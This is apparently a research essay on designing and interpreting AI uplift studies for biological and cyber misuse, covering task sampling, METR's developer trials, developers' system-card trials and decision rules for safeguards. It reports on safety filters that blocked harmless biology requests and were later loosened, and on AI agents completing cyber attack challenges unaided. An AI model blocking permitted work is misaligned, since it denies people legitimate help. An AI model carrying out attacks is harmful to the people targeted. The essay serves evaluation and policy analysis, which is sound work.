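|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 150 | 7.9 | −8 to 28 | 6 |
| 25 | 5 | 30 | 5.1 | 0 to 20 | 14 |
| 75 | 5 | 10 | 4.4 | 1 to 19 | 25 |

The intervals treat the tasks as random and use the t-distribution. Going from five tasks to 25 cuts the width of the interval almost in half without any extra attempts. Going from 25 to 75 narrows it only slightly more, because by then most of the uncertainty comes from the people. As the last column shows, a study with 75 tasks has almost no information about any one of them, so a team that worries about a particular step of an attack should give that step more attempts.

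Matrix sampling works only if both arms get the same mixture of tasks. Otherwise, the difference between the arms partly reflects the difficulty of their tasks. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, describe the same problem in tests of language models, where an average over a subset of questions partly reflects how hard that subset is. The safest method is to randomise people to the two arms separately within each set of tasks. Task difficulty then affects both arms equally, as it does when everyone attempts the same tasks.

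### When tasks are long or expensive

Long tasks make matrix sampling harder, though length alone doesn't rule it out. Suppose a cyber challenge takes a whole day, and each of the 150 people can attempt only one. If the study has 15 simulated networks with ten people on each, five per arm, the standard error is about 7.5 points. Having everyone attempt the same five tasks gives a slightly larger standard error, 7.9 points, and requires five times as many attempts.

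The larger obstacle is what each task costs to set up. Somebody has to build and test every simulated network, and a new laboratory task needs equipment, materials and a way to score it. For a fixed budget, the earlier variance formula implies that the error is smallest when

tasks / people = (τ / 2s) × √(cost of one person / cost of one task)

In the invented study, τ/2s is 15/50 = 0.3. If adding a task costs as much as adding a person, the best number of tasks for 150 people is 45. If a task costs as much as ten people, the best number is about 14, and if it costs as much as 100 people, it is four or five. A wet-lab trial with five tasks may therefore be a sensible use of its budget, even though it leaves the effect on other tasks very uncertain.

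Matrix sampling cannot measure completion of a whole chain of steps, because no participant would attempt every step. It also fails when a task needs the product of an earlier one, unless staff supply that product. Virus production was such a task in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A trial could combine the two approaches by having most people attempt the full chain and the rest attempt other versions of its separate steps.

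### Letting each person work in both conditions

A crossover design is a within-person design in which researchers randomise whether each person starts with or without AI. If 150 people each attempt four tasks, two in each condition, lasting differences between people cancel out. Under the same assumptions, the people then contribute about 7.5 to the variance of the average uplift. With separate arms and four tasks each, they would contribute 18.2, and the study would need about 360 people to match the crossover. This comparison assumes that AI helps everyone equally.

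Randomising whether participants work with AI first or second prevents practice from biasing the average result. Suppose people average 40 points without AI and 50 with it, and practice adds 6 points in the second period. Those who use AI first score 50 and then 46, a difference of 4 in favour of AI. Those who use AI second score 40 and then 56, a difference of 16. The average of the two differences is 10, which is the true effect. A study in which AI always came second, as in Meta's cyber trial, would estimate the effect as 16.

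Randomising the order of conditions doesn't remove carry-over, which occurs when one condition changes how people perform in the next. Suppose people score 50 with AI and 40 without it, and practice has no effect. If those who start with AI learn something from it that adds 4 points to their later unaided scores, the difference between their two scores falls to 6. The difference for the other group is still 10, so with equal groups the measured uplift averages 8. Carry-over can also exaggerate uplift, for instance if people who have got used to AI make less effort without it.

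Drug trials leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can wear off, but knowledge doesn't wear off so predictably. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people alternated between conditions for two months. They could have learned virology from the models and used it on later questions without AI, which would have made the measured uplift too small. Researchers can avoid carry-over by comparing the arms in the first period alone, but this loses most of the precision that the crossover was meant to provide. They can also keep related tasks apart, so that what people learn in one condition is of little use in the other.

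### METR's developer trials

METR's 2025 trial randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI, and METR then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

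The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. The result applies to AI tools from the first half of 2025.

This design gets many tasks from a few people. The task population is also much clearer than in most uplift studies, because the tasks are work the developers meant to do anyway. However, nobody can fix the same bug twice, so each task is attempted in only one condition, and differences in difficulty between tasks no longer cancel out when the conditions are compared. In the raw data, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. By chance, the tasks in that condition were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for those forecasts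 reduced the figure to 19%. Becker and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. Adjusting for forecasts that accurate removes roughly a third of the variance, which improves precision about as much as adding 50% more tasks.

The many tasks can't make up for having only 16 developers. If the effect of AI varied between developers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that variation alone would contribute a standard error of 5 points. The projects were also large, old and very familiar to the developers, and the tasks were fairly short, averaging two hours. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might speed up work on new or unfamiliar code.

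METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). They consider these figures unreliable, mainly because participants had begun to avoid working without AI. Some developers declined to join, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. A pay cut to $50 an hour probably made this avoidance worse.

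Random assignment prevents bias only among the tasks that enter the study. If developers withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, the submitted tasks are a biased sample, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, puts the speed-up at roughly 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made the gap larger, so the true gap may be smaller. TFD also gives a deliberately high overall estimate of 20%, which assumes that half of the tasks or developers are missing. METR's survey doesn't show that so many are missing, since a developer who withheld some tasks may have withheld only a few.

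METR's other methods also have problems with task selection. METR (2026) estimated time savings from transcripts of coding agents, but transcripts leave out the work people do without AI, so the estimate is probably too high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff, who knew that participants' beliefs about AI's effect in the first trial differed from the measured effect, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work.

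The newest design returns to a task chosen by the researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants never had to work without AI and could not withhold tasks. However, METR's earlier trials covered a wide range of tasks, while this study used only one, so it can't estimate how much the speed-up varies between tasks. It also compares the two models with each other, not with working unaided.

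### Which tasks still carry information

Item response theory, a set of models from educational testing, can help researchers choose among candidate tasks. It estimates people's ability and the tasks' difficulty together, on one scale. The usual formula for the chance that a person with ability θ completes a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The task's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises with ability. If a is the same for every task, the formula is the ability and easiness part of the earlier multilevel model.

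A task provides the most information about people who have a 50% chance of completing it. The amount is a²P(1 − P), where P is the person's chance of completing the task and a is how sharply the task distinguishes between people of different ability. This is 0.25a² when P is 50% but only about 0.01a² when P is 99%, so about 25 tasks that someone almost always completes provide as much information about their ability as one that they complete half the time. Choosing informative questions can therefore make tests much shorter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies this method to the answers that 192 language models gave to over 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks, and predicts a model's performance from only 1% to 3% of the questions.

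*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, RAND, August 2026) uses item response theory to examine what biology benchmarks can still reveal about new models. It concludes that many tasks are no longer informative and calls those that still are a "discriminating frontier". Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks, so averaging over a whole benchmark would dilute those gains with tasks on which scores can change little. The research organisation Epoch AI likewise finds that every publicly described biorisk benchmark has quickly saturated, including those designed to capture practical laboratory skills.

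A question that no longer distinguishes between models may still be a good task for an uplift study. If a model answers it correctly 99% of the time and novices do so 10% of the time, the study can measure how much of the gap of almost 90 percentage points novices close with the model's help. Researchers should therefore judge difficulty by how well people perform. They should also avoid keeping only the tasks that measure ability best, because dropping the rest would change the task population, and AI may help unusually much or little with the tasks that remain.

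### When the AI itself varies

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so two equally able people may get different help with the same task. Peh and colleagues treat this as a separate source of error in tests of how well individuals work with AI. Their formula for the number of tasks such a test needs, with their symbols simplified, is

n ≥ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (T + A + R/k) / S

Here ρ is the desired reliability, the share of the variation in people's average scores that reflects lasting differences in skill. S is the variance of that skill, and T is the variance from the same person doing better on some tasks than on others. A is the variance from the AI's randomness, R is the variance from disagreement between raters, and k is the number of raters per answer. If S = 1, T = 2, A = 0.5 and R = 0.5, with one rater and a desired reliability of 0.8, the test needs 4 × 3 = 12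 tasks, or 10 without the AI's randomness.

The formula is for ranking people, which requires a precise score for each person. An uplift study needs only the average for each arm, where this kind of luck mostly evens out. In the invented study with 150 people and five tasks each, randomness with a standard deviation of 20 points per attempt would contribute only about 1 to the variance, compared with 45 from the choice of tasks. The contribution rises to 20²/5 = 80 if researchers generate one AI answer per task and show it to everyone, because the study then has only five draws of the AI's behaviour.

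Small changes to a task can also affect how well AI does on it. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to one task without changing the human part, the share of runs in which the model made a particular mistake fell from 90% to 40%. If each version had ten runs, the p-value is about 0.06, so the difference may be due to chance. They tested only one model and are developing a commercial test, but checking every new version of a task, as they suggest, takes little effort. Researchers running an uplift study could write several versions of each task and assign them at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

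### What practitioners recommend

Many of these problems came up in July and August 2025, when Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. They had approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 they interviewed worked at an AI company. They identified ten problems and nine groups of remedies, several of which address more than one problem. The table pairs each problem with a remedy or partial remedy.

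| Problem | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The study's question doesn't match the decision | Ask decision makers and experts about the tasks before the study starts |
| The tasks cover only some pathways | Build shared libraries of tasks |
| It is unclear what the control group should have | Agree on standard control conditions |
| The relevant people are hard to recruit | Study real product launches that reach users in phases |
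| Participants differ in how well they use AI | Measure this skill, or train everyone first |
| The model changes during the study | Get access to a fixed version |
| The control group uses AI, or the arms share information | Block and monitor AI use, separate the arms, and let people admit violations without penalty |
| Participants know which arm they are in | Hide the arms from graders and analysts |
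| Secrecy keeps details out of reports | Give trusted readers more detail than the public |
| Results are hard to compare across models and over time | Use common tasks and controls, and record the model version |

Shared task libraries would help most with the problems in this section, because several organisations could split the cost of writing, piloting and scoring a task. Paskov and colleagues warn that researchers might then converge on what is measurable instead of what matters. Every study might also use the same few tasks. If ten studies like the invented one all use the same five tasks, the tasks still contribute 45 to the variance of the combined estimate. If each study draws its own five from a large library, that falls to about 225/50 = 4.5. A library should therefore have many more tasks than any single study needs, and studies should draw from it at random. Its managers would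 also have to keep some tasks private and replace others regularly, since answers leak and models may train on them.

### Widening coverage without more participants

The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a cheaper way to cover more tasks. In *Long-Form Tasks*, a report from before February 2025, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink ask a model to write detailed instructions for a scientific project, such as genetically modifying a petunia. Another model grades the instructions from 0 to 10 against a rubric written by experts, and a score of at least 5 means they are feasible. A second score gives partial credit, so two sets of instructions that fail for the same reason can still get different scores.

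This involves no human participants, so it measures the quality of the help a model offers, not uplift. The automatic grades also need checking. On the petunia task, the grader rated 86% of plans by OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, but when experts checked a small subset of the plans it had passed, they lowered the grades of more than 70% of them. They disagreed mainly because the grader often didn't mark plans down for omitting a detail that the rubric required. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, also say that their automatic grader needs a more rigorous test of accuracy. New tasks also take a lot of work, because experts must write and refine a rubric for each. Pencharz and colleagues had developed only a handful.

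Long-form tasks could still make a human study more precise if their scores predict uplift. Suppose a team has scores for 100 tasks and runs five of them with people. If the scores correlate at 0.7 with uplift, they explain about half of its variance, and the tasks' contribution to the variance of the study's estimate could fall from 45 to about 24. Running about four more tasks with people would have a similar effect. The gain would be smaller in practice, because five tasks are too few to estimate the relationship well, and nobody knows the true correlation. Pencharz and colleagues doubt that written plans predict success in a laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

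Meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, is another way to cover more tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments and found that people did better with AI than alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The number of items per experiment ranged from 15 to 500, but the weights depended only on the variance across participants. An experiment with many people and few items could therefore count for more than its evidence about tasks justified, which repeats the fixed-task mistake within each study. Their model partly compensates by allowing results to vary between experiments.

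The same researchers now have AI agents that find new studies and update the results automatically. The October 2026 version, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. The average benefit over people working alone is 0.53 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.61. The researchers estimate that about 93% of the variation between effects reflects real differences rather than sampling error. If the papers were independent and counted about equally, this interval would imply that effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. The effect in a new study could then lie between about −1.1 and 2.1, and in about a quarter of studies people would do worse with AI than alone.

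Pooling so many different experiments gives a precise average over whichever tasks researchers chose to study and publish, which is not a defined population. AutoAnalysis also excludes preprints and technical reports, so it misses many safety studies, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4. A smaller meta-analysis of biology or cyber uplift trials would be more relevant, but it would combine results for models from different years. A trial from 2024 adds tasks to the pool, but it only measures how much a 2024 model helps with them. Pooling would work better if several teams ran different tasks from one library with the same model in the same few months and shared their results for each person and task.

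## What safety decisions can draw from uplift results

Developers can't wait for pooled trials of that kind before deciding whether to release a model. In biology, they have often relied on a small trial of their own, based on a single scenario.

### Developers' own trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run the earlier trials of GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the comparison presumably covered only recent models. Anthropic's trial tested Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric of key steps.

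Expert testers also saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, according to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, but the model made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the degree of uplift that calls for ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards.

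For later models, Anthropic ran trials with PhD-level biologists. The trial of Claude Opus 4.5 found a 1.97-fold uplift over the internet alone on a virus reconstruction task. Anthropic describes the next round in the system card, the safety report it published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric and looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

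| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days available | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, which had only six members. A trial with groups of 12 and 6 has 80% power only if AI raises scores by about 1.5 standard deviations, so it would often miss smaller effects. The results are also unstable. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had one less day, or by chance.

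The ratios are even less stable. The average rubric score with Mythos Preview was 0.64 out of 1. The control group's score has been read as either 0.37 or 0.27, which gives a ratio of either 1.7 or 2.4. The lower ratio is below the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, even though people with Mythos Preview made fewer critical errors. The control group had six people, too few to support a comparison between models that depends on dividing by their average score.

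Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem because it depends only on how well people do with the model, but for the same reason it isn't a threshold for uplift. If the control group had also averaged 1.7 critical failures, the result would still have counted as notable, even though AI had made no difference.

A second trial of Mythos Preview had no control group. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan was both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable. No plan met this criterion, but the chance that at least one will meet it rises with the number of participants. If each person had a 5% chance of producing such a plan, a trial with ten people would produce at least one about 40% of the time, and a trial with 100 people almost always would.

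### The newest system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, applies two thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons. It meets CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, and made the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026) three weeks later.

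The evidence about Mythos 5.1 came partly from experts who rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. In another test, five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. The biologists on two teams specialized in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and Anthropic infers that the model largely closed the gap in expertise.

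That exercise compared specialists with generalists, both using AI, so it can't show how either group would have done without AI. It also had only five teams. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Anthropic's November trial of Mythos 5.2 used two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants each. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Of the 32 participants, 27 believed the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. The trial had no control group, so the graders' estimates and the participants' beliefs are only opinions about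 what would have happened without the model. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2 but asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how close 15 working days is to that threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists targeted red-teaming for biology and cyber among its tests, but red-teaming without a control group can't measure uplift.

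### Why one scenario can't show variation between tasks

Suppose a trial measures an uplift of 20 points on its only scenario, with no error. AI might add 20 points on every scenario of that kind. Or it might add nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between scenarios, and the developer happened to pick one that was a standard deviation above the average. Both possibilities would produce the same data, so recruiting more biologists or graders would not show which is true.

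An analyst can't estimate a standard deviation between scenarios from only one scenario. The calculation adds up the squared distances from the average and divides by the number of scenarios minus one, which here gives zero divided by zero. The 96 points of the virology rubric don't help, since they all describe one protocol for one virus.

Testing two scenarios, as the trial of Mythos 5.2 did, is only slightly better than testing one for estimating how much uplift varies between scenarios. If the uplifts come from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 32 times the estimate. This is so wide that, in practice, the developer still has to assume a value.

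Reusing one scenario makes a trend across models easier to see, because the difficulty stays the same when biologists write the same protocol with each new model. But the trend applies only to that protocol, and models could improve much more or less on others.

### Reading the upper end of the interval

A decision maker who hears that a trial found no significant uplift should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the smallest uplift that would matter. In any trial, an interval entirely below that threshold is reassuring, and one entirely above it is a warning. If the threshold is inside the interval, the result is inconclusive about whether the uplift is large enough to matter, regardless of the p-value.

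In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the internet arm, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of the completion rate. If the logarithm of the ratio has a normal distribution and the analyst starts with no opinion about its size, the chance that AI at least doubled completion is roughly 6%. The pooled model of all five tasks gives a chance of roughly 8%, and about 13% for a new task. A decision maker might still want to act on these small chances if the harm were large enough.

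The same check works for expert ratings. Under Anthropic's rule in April, if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, rated a model 4, that would suggest it had reached CB-2. None of the more than a dozen experts who tested Mythos Preview gave it a 4. With 13 experts, the true share of experts who would give it a 4 could be as high as about 20% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which is below a third. With three experts, as in chemistry for Mythos 5.1, the share could be as high as 63%.

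*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but objects that the judgment depends too much on a small number of experts and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of it. Adding experts would narrow the interval for the share who give a 4, but it would not show whether the scenarios they tried were typical.

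### An average score and a step that blocks everything

A model can raise people's average score on a task without enabling any of them to complete it. In the Mythos Preview trial, people with the model scored an average of 0.64 on the rubric, far above the control group, but none of them wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Someone who saw only the average would think the participants were about two thirds of the way to success.

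The opposite mistake is to assume that a task far from completion will stay that way. Suppose the 18 possible critical failures are equally likely and independent. With an average of 4.3 failures per protocol, about 0.7% of protocols would have none. That share would rise to 15% at an average of 1.8, which is Anthropic's threshold, and to 36% at an average of 1.0. A fairly steady improvement in the average could therefore produce a sudden jump in working protocols. The exact figures are unreliable because failures cluster. Still, Mowshowitz worries about this kind of jump and doubts that Anthropic's current methods would detect it in advance.

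Decision makers need the result for every necessary step as well as the average. They should also ask whether an attacker could get around a step where AI helps little, for example by consulting one expert or buying a product instead of making it. Such an attacker may need AI's help only with the other steps.

### From written answers to the laboratory

Written tests are cheaper than laboratory trials, so decision makers often have only written results. In February 2026, two trials appeared to show how misleading written results can be. Zhang and colleagues found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on written biology questions, while Hong and colleagues found no gain in completing the core laboratory tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* attributes the contrast to the physical side of laboratory work, and notes that participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more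 helpful than any single language model. Sterile technique may be easier to learn by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

Manual work may explain the gap between the two trials, but the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, so comparing them can't establish how much of the gap comes from manual work. A better test would have the same people plan a procedure and then carry it out, with AI access randomised separately for each stage.

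How much a gain in written planning matters depends on who does the physical work. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who can write a workable plan from 5% to 17%. If a novice with a workable plan has a 10% chance of carrying it out, overall success rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. If trained staff or an automated laboratory carry out the plan, with an 80% chance of success, overall success rises from 4% to 13.6%, a gain of 9.6 points. *From Protocol to Pipette* identifies this second arrangement as the next important experiment. Until someone runs it, a null result from novices who do the physical work themselves is weak reassurance about novices who can hire someone else to do it.

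### Eight months later, agents finished the challenges

In RAND's human trial, almost nobody completed the two harder attack chains in eight hours, even with the leading chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to AI agents available in April 2026, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and programs by itself. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when processes stalled.

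This follow-up had no novices and no control group, so it isn't an uplift study. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anybody who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is more convincing than it would be in biology, because the agent does nearly all the work and leaves little for a novice to get wrong. But researchers may recognise a stalled process that would confuse a beginner. A cheap trial in which novices supervise the agents could check this.

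The human trial used chatbots and the follow-up used agents, so the change in results reflects a new kind of tool as well as better models. In one run, an agent also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so the reported time and cost may be lower than for an attack from the beginning.

The follow-up used the same few challenges as the human trial, so it can't show how often agents would succeed against other systems. One success on a hard task is still enough to refute the claim that such attacks are beyond people without expertise, though one failure wouldn't prove it. The targets also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding people who detect and counter the attack, and note that AI may help defenders too, which attack-only tests don't measure.

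RAND's trial was out of date about three months after its last human session in January 2026. A null result is out of date as soon as a better model or tool appears. A positive result stays valid longer because later models will usually help at least as much, although developers may block that help with new safeguards.

### Trials take weeks and release decisions take days

Drawing on the laboratory trial, METR points out that a rigorous trial needs many weeks, but a developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. It proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every model. If benchmark scores and measured uplift moved together across several trials, the scores would become a better guide to uplift between trials.

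Two trials a year would still miss most releases. Anthropic alone released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 in November. METR suggests testing several models together, since most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding a model is easy. But splitting the same participants among more arms makes each comparison less precise. With 153 people in three arms instead of two, the interval for the difference between any two arms would be about 22% wider.

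METR adds that the plan works only when a release is reversible. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so evidence that arrives after the release comes too late.

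Safeguards take months to build, so METR treats when to start building a safeguard and when to rely on it as separate decisions. It argues that a developer should have safeguards tested and ready before any trial shows they are needed. Using them early also gives the developer time to reduce how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

Trial results may also differ from what people could do outside the trial. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. A motivated attacker with more time might learn to use the models better. METR warns against relying on trials alone for this reason, but also thinks this one was a good reason to lower some risk estimates. Lowering them is reasonable for the models of mid-2025 and for large absolute gains, which the trial ruled out.

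### A simple decision rule

Let p be the probability that uplift exceeds a threshold, H the harm that an action would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the action. The rule is to act when

p × H > C

or equivalently when p is greater than C/H. The rule treats uplift below the threshold as harmless, which is a simplification. A fuller version would estimate the harm at each level of uplift and average over all of them.

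The invented study from earlier sections had 150 people, five tasks and an average uplift of 10 points. Suppose that uplift above 15 points would be dangerous and would cause 100 units of harm over the next year. Treating the tasks as random gives an interval from −8 to 28 and, if the analyst starts with no opinion about the uplift, a 27% chance that it exceeds 15. Treating them as fixed gives an interval from 2 to 18 and a chance of 11%. The developer can monitor use, filter biology questions or withhold the model:

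| Action | Harm prevented | Cost | Probability needed | At 27% | At 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20 | 1 | 5% | Act | Act |
| Filtering | 80 | 15 | 19% | Act | Don't act |
| Withholding | 100 | 60 | 60% | Don't act | Don't act |

At 27%, the same wide interval justifies monitoring or filtering but not withholding. If the loss from withholding were 20 units instead of 60, perhaps because a nearly identical model was already on sale, the interval would justify withholding too. Nobody can therefore judge whether the evidence is strong enough without specifying the action and the loss it would cause.

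The table also shows that ignoring variation between tasks narrows the interval, so a dangerous uplift looks less likely and filtering no longer seems worthwhile. More uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, though. If the threshold were 5 points, which is below the estimate, the chance of exceeding it would be 89% if tasks are treated as fixed and 73% if they are treated as random.

A developer can also use the rule to compare acting now with waiting for a better study. Suppose a perfect trial would take three months, and that losses from harm and from filtering are spread evenly over the year. Leaving out harm that the filter would not prevent, the expected loss over the year is 21.6 units without a filter and 15 with one. If the developer tests first and adds the filter only if necessary, the loss is about 8.4. The loss is lowest, at about 6.8, if the developer filters during the test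 and removes the filter when the result is reassuring. A real trial would leave some doubt, so testing would reduce the loss by less.

Anthropic writes in the Mythos 5.1 card that it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This makes sense if safeguards are already in place and would stay whatever the trial found, but less sense if a reassuring result could have allowed the company to relax them.

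### Where the harm figure comes from

An uplift study can inform p, but H has to come from other sources and is often more uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the risk from cyberattacks as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Uplift studies usually measure only the chance of success. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the total risk would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), but a perfect trial of the chance of success would find only a 20% increase.

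Murray and colleagues built nine such models with the help of cybersecurity experts. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated total risk, with contributions from all four factors. Experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they publish mainly so that experts can see where their views differ.

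An uplift trial, however large, can't measure how much dangerous uplift would raise the chance of an attack, and a safety decision can depend on that number. Suppose a biological attack would cause $10 trillion of damage and a filter costs $50 million a year. If dangerous uplift would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year, H is $1 billion, and the filter is worthwhile whenever p is above 5%. All three probabilities from the laboratory trial (6%, 8% and 13%) are above that. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, p has to exceed 50%. If it is 1 in a million, H is only $10 million, and the filter isn't worthwhile even if dangerous uplift is certain.

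In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic explains that it had no formal cyber threshold mainly because it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. More trials of novice hackers would not have resolved that uncertainty.

### Precaution and the case against it

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 is an example of precaution. The company applied the stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe enough without them, though it did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. The argument for this approach is that omitting a necessary safeguard could contribute to a pandemic, which nobody can undo, whereas a developer can later remove a filter it turns out not to need. Small studies also often miss real effects, so waiting for a significant result means waiting until the effect is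 very large or an attack has happened.

Critics can reply that restrictions are certain to burden people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that these safeguards, which triggered in under 5% of sessions, sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut its biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology, toxicology and drug design stayed restricted, and Forkast noted that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Delays to new medicines also cause deaths, although nobody can identify the patients.

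The other objection is about incentives. A developer that must act whenever it can't rule out a dangerous uplift will have to act after any weak study. In the invented study, a measured uplift of zero would have an interval from −18 to 18 with five tasks, which doesn't rule out an uplift of 15 points. With 25 tasks, the interval would narrow to −10 to 10 and exclude 15 points. If a policy restricts the model in both cases, the developer has no reason to pay for the larger study. But acting only on a significant result is worse, because a developer that wants to release a model would then benefit from running a small study that finds nothing.

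Under the decision rule, weak evidence is enough to justify a measure that imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, such as monitoring, so demanding a statistically significant result would be a mistake. The same evidence is too weak to justify a burdensome measure that is hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban on a field of research, unless the potential harm is enormous. The case for precaution is stronger when a model's weights will be published than when the model stays on the developer's servers, because publication can't be reversed.

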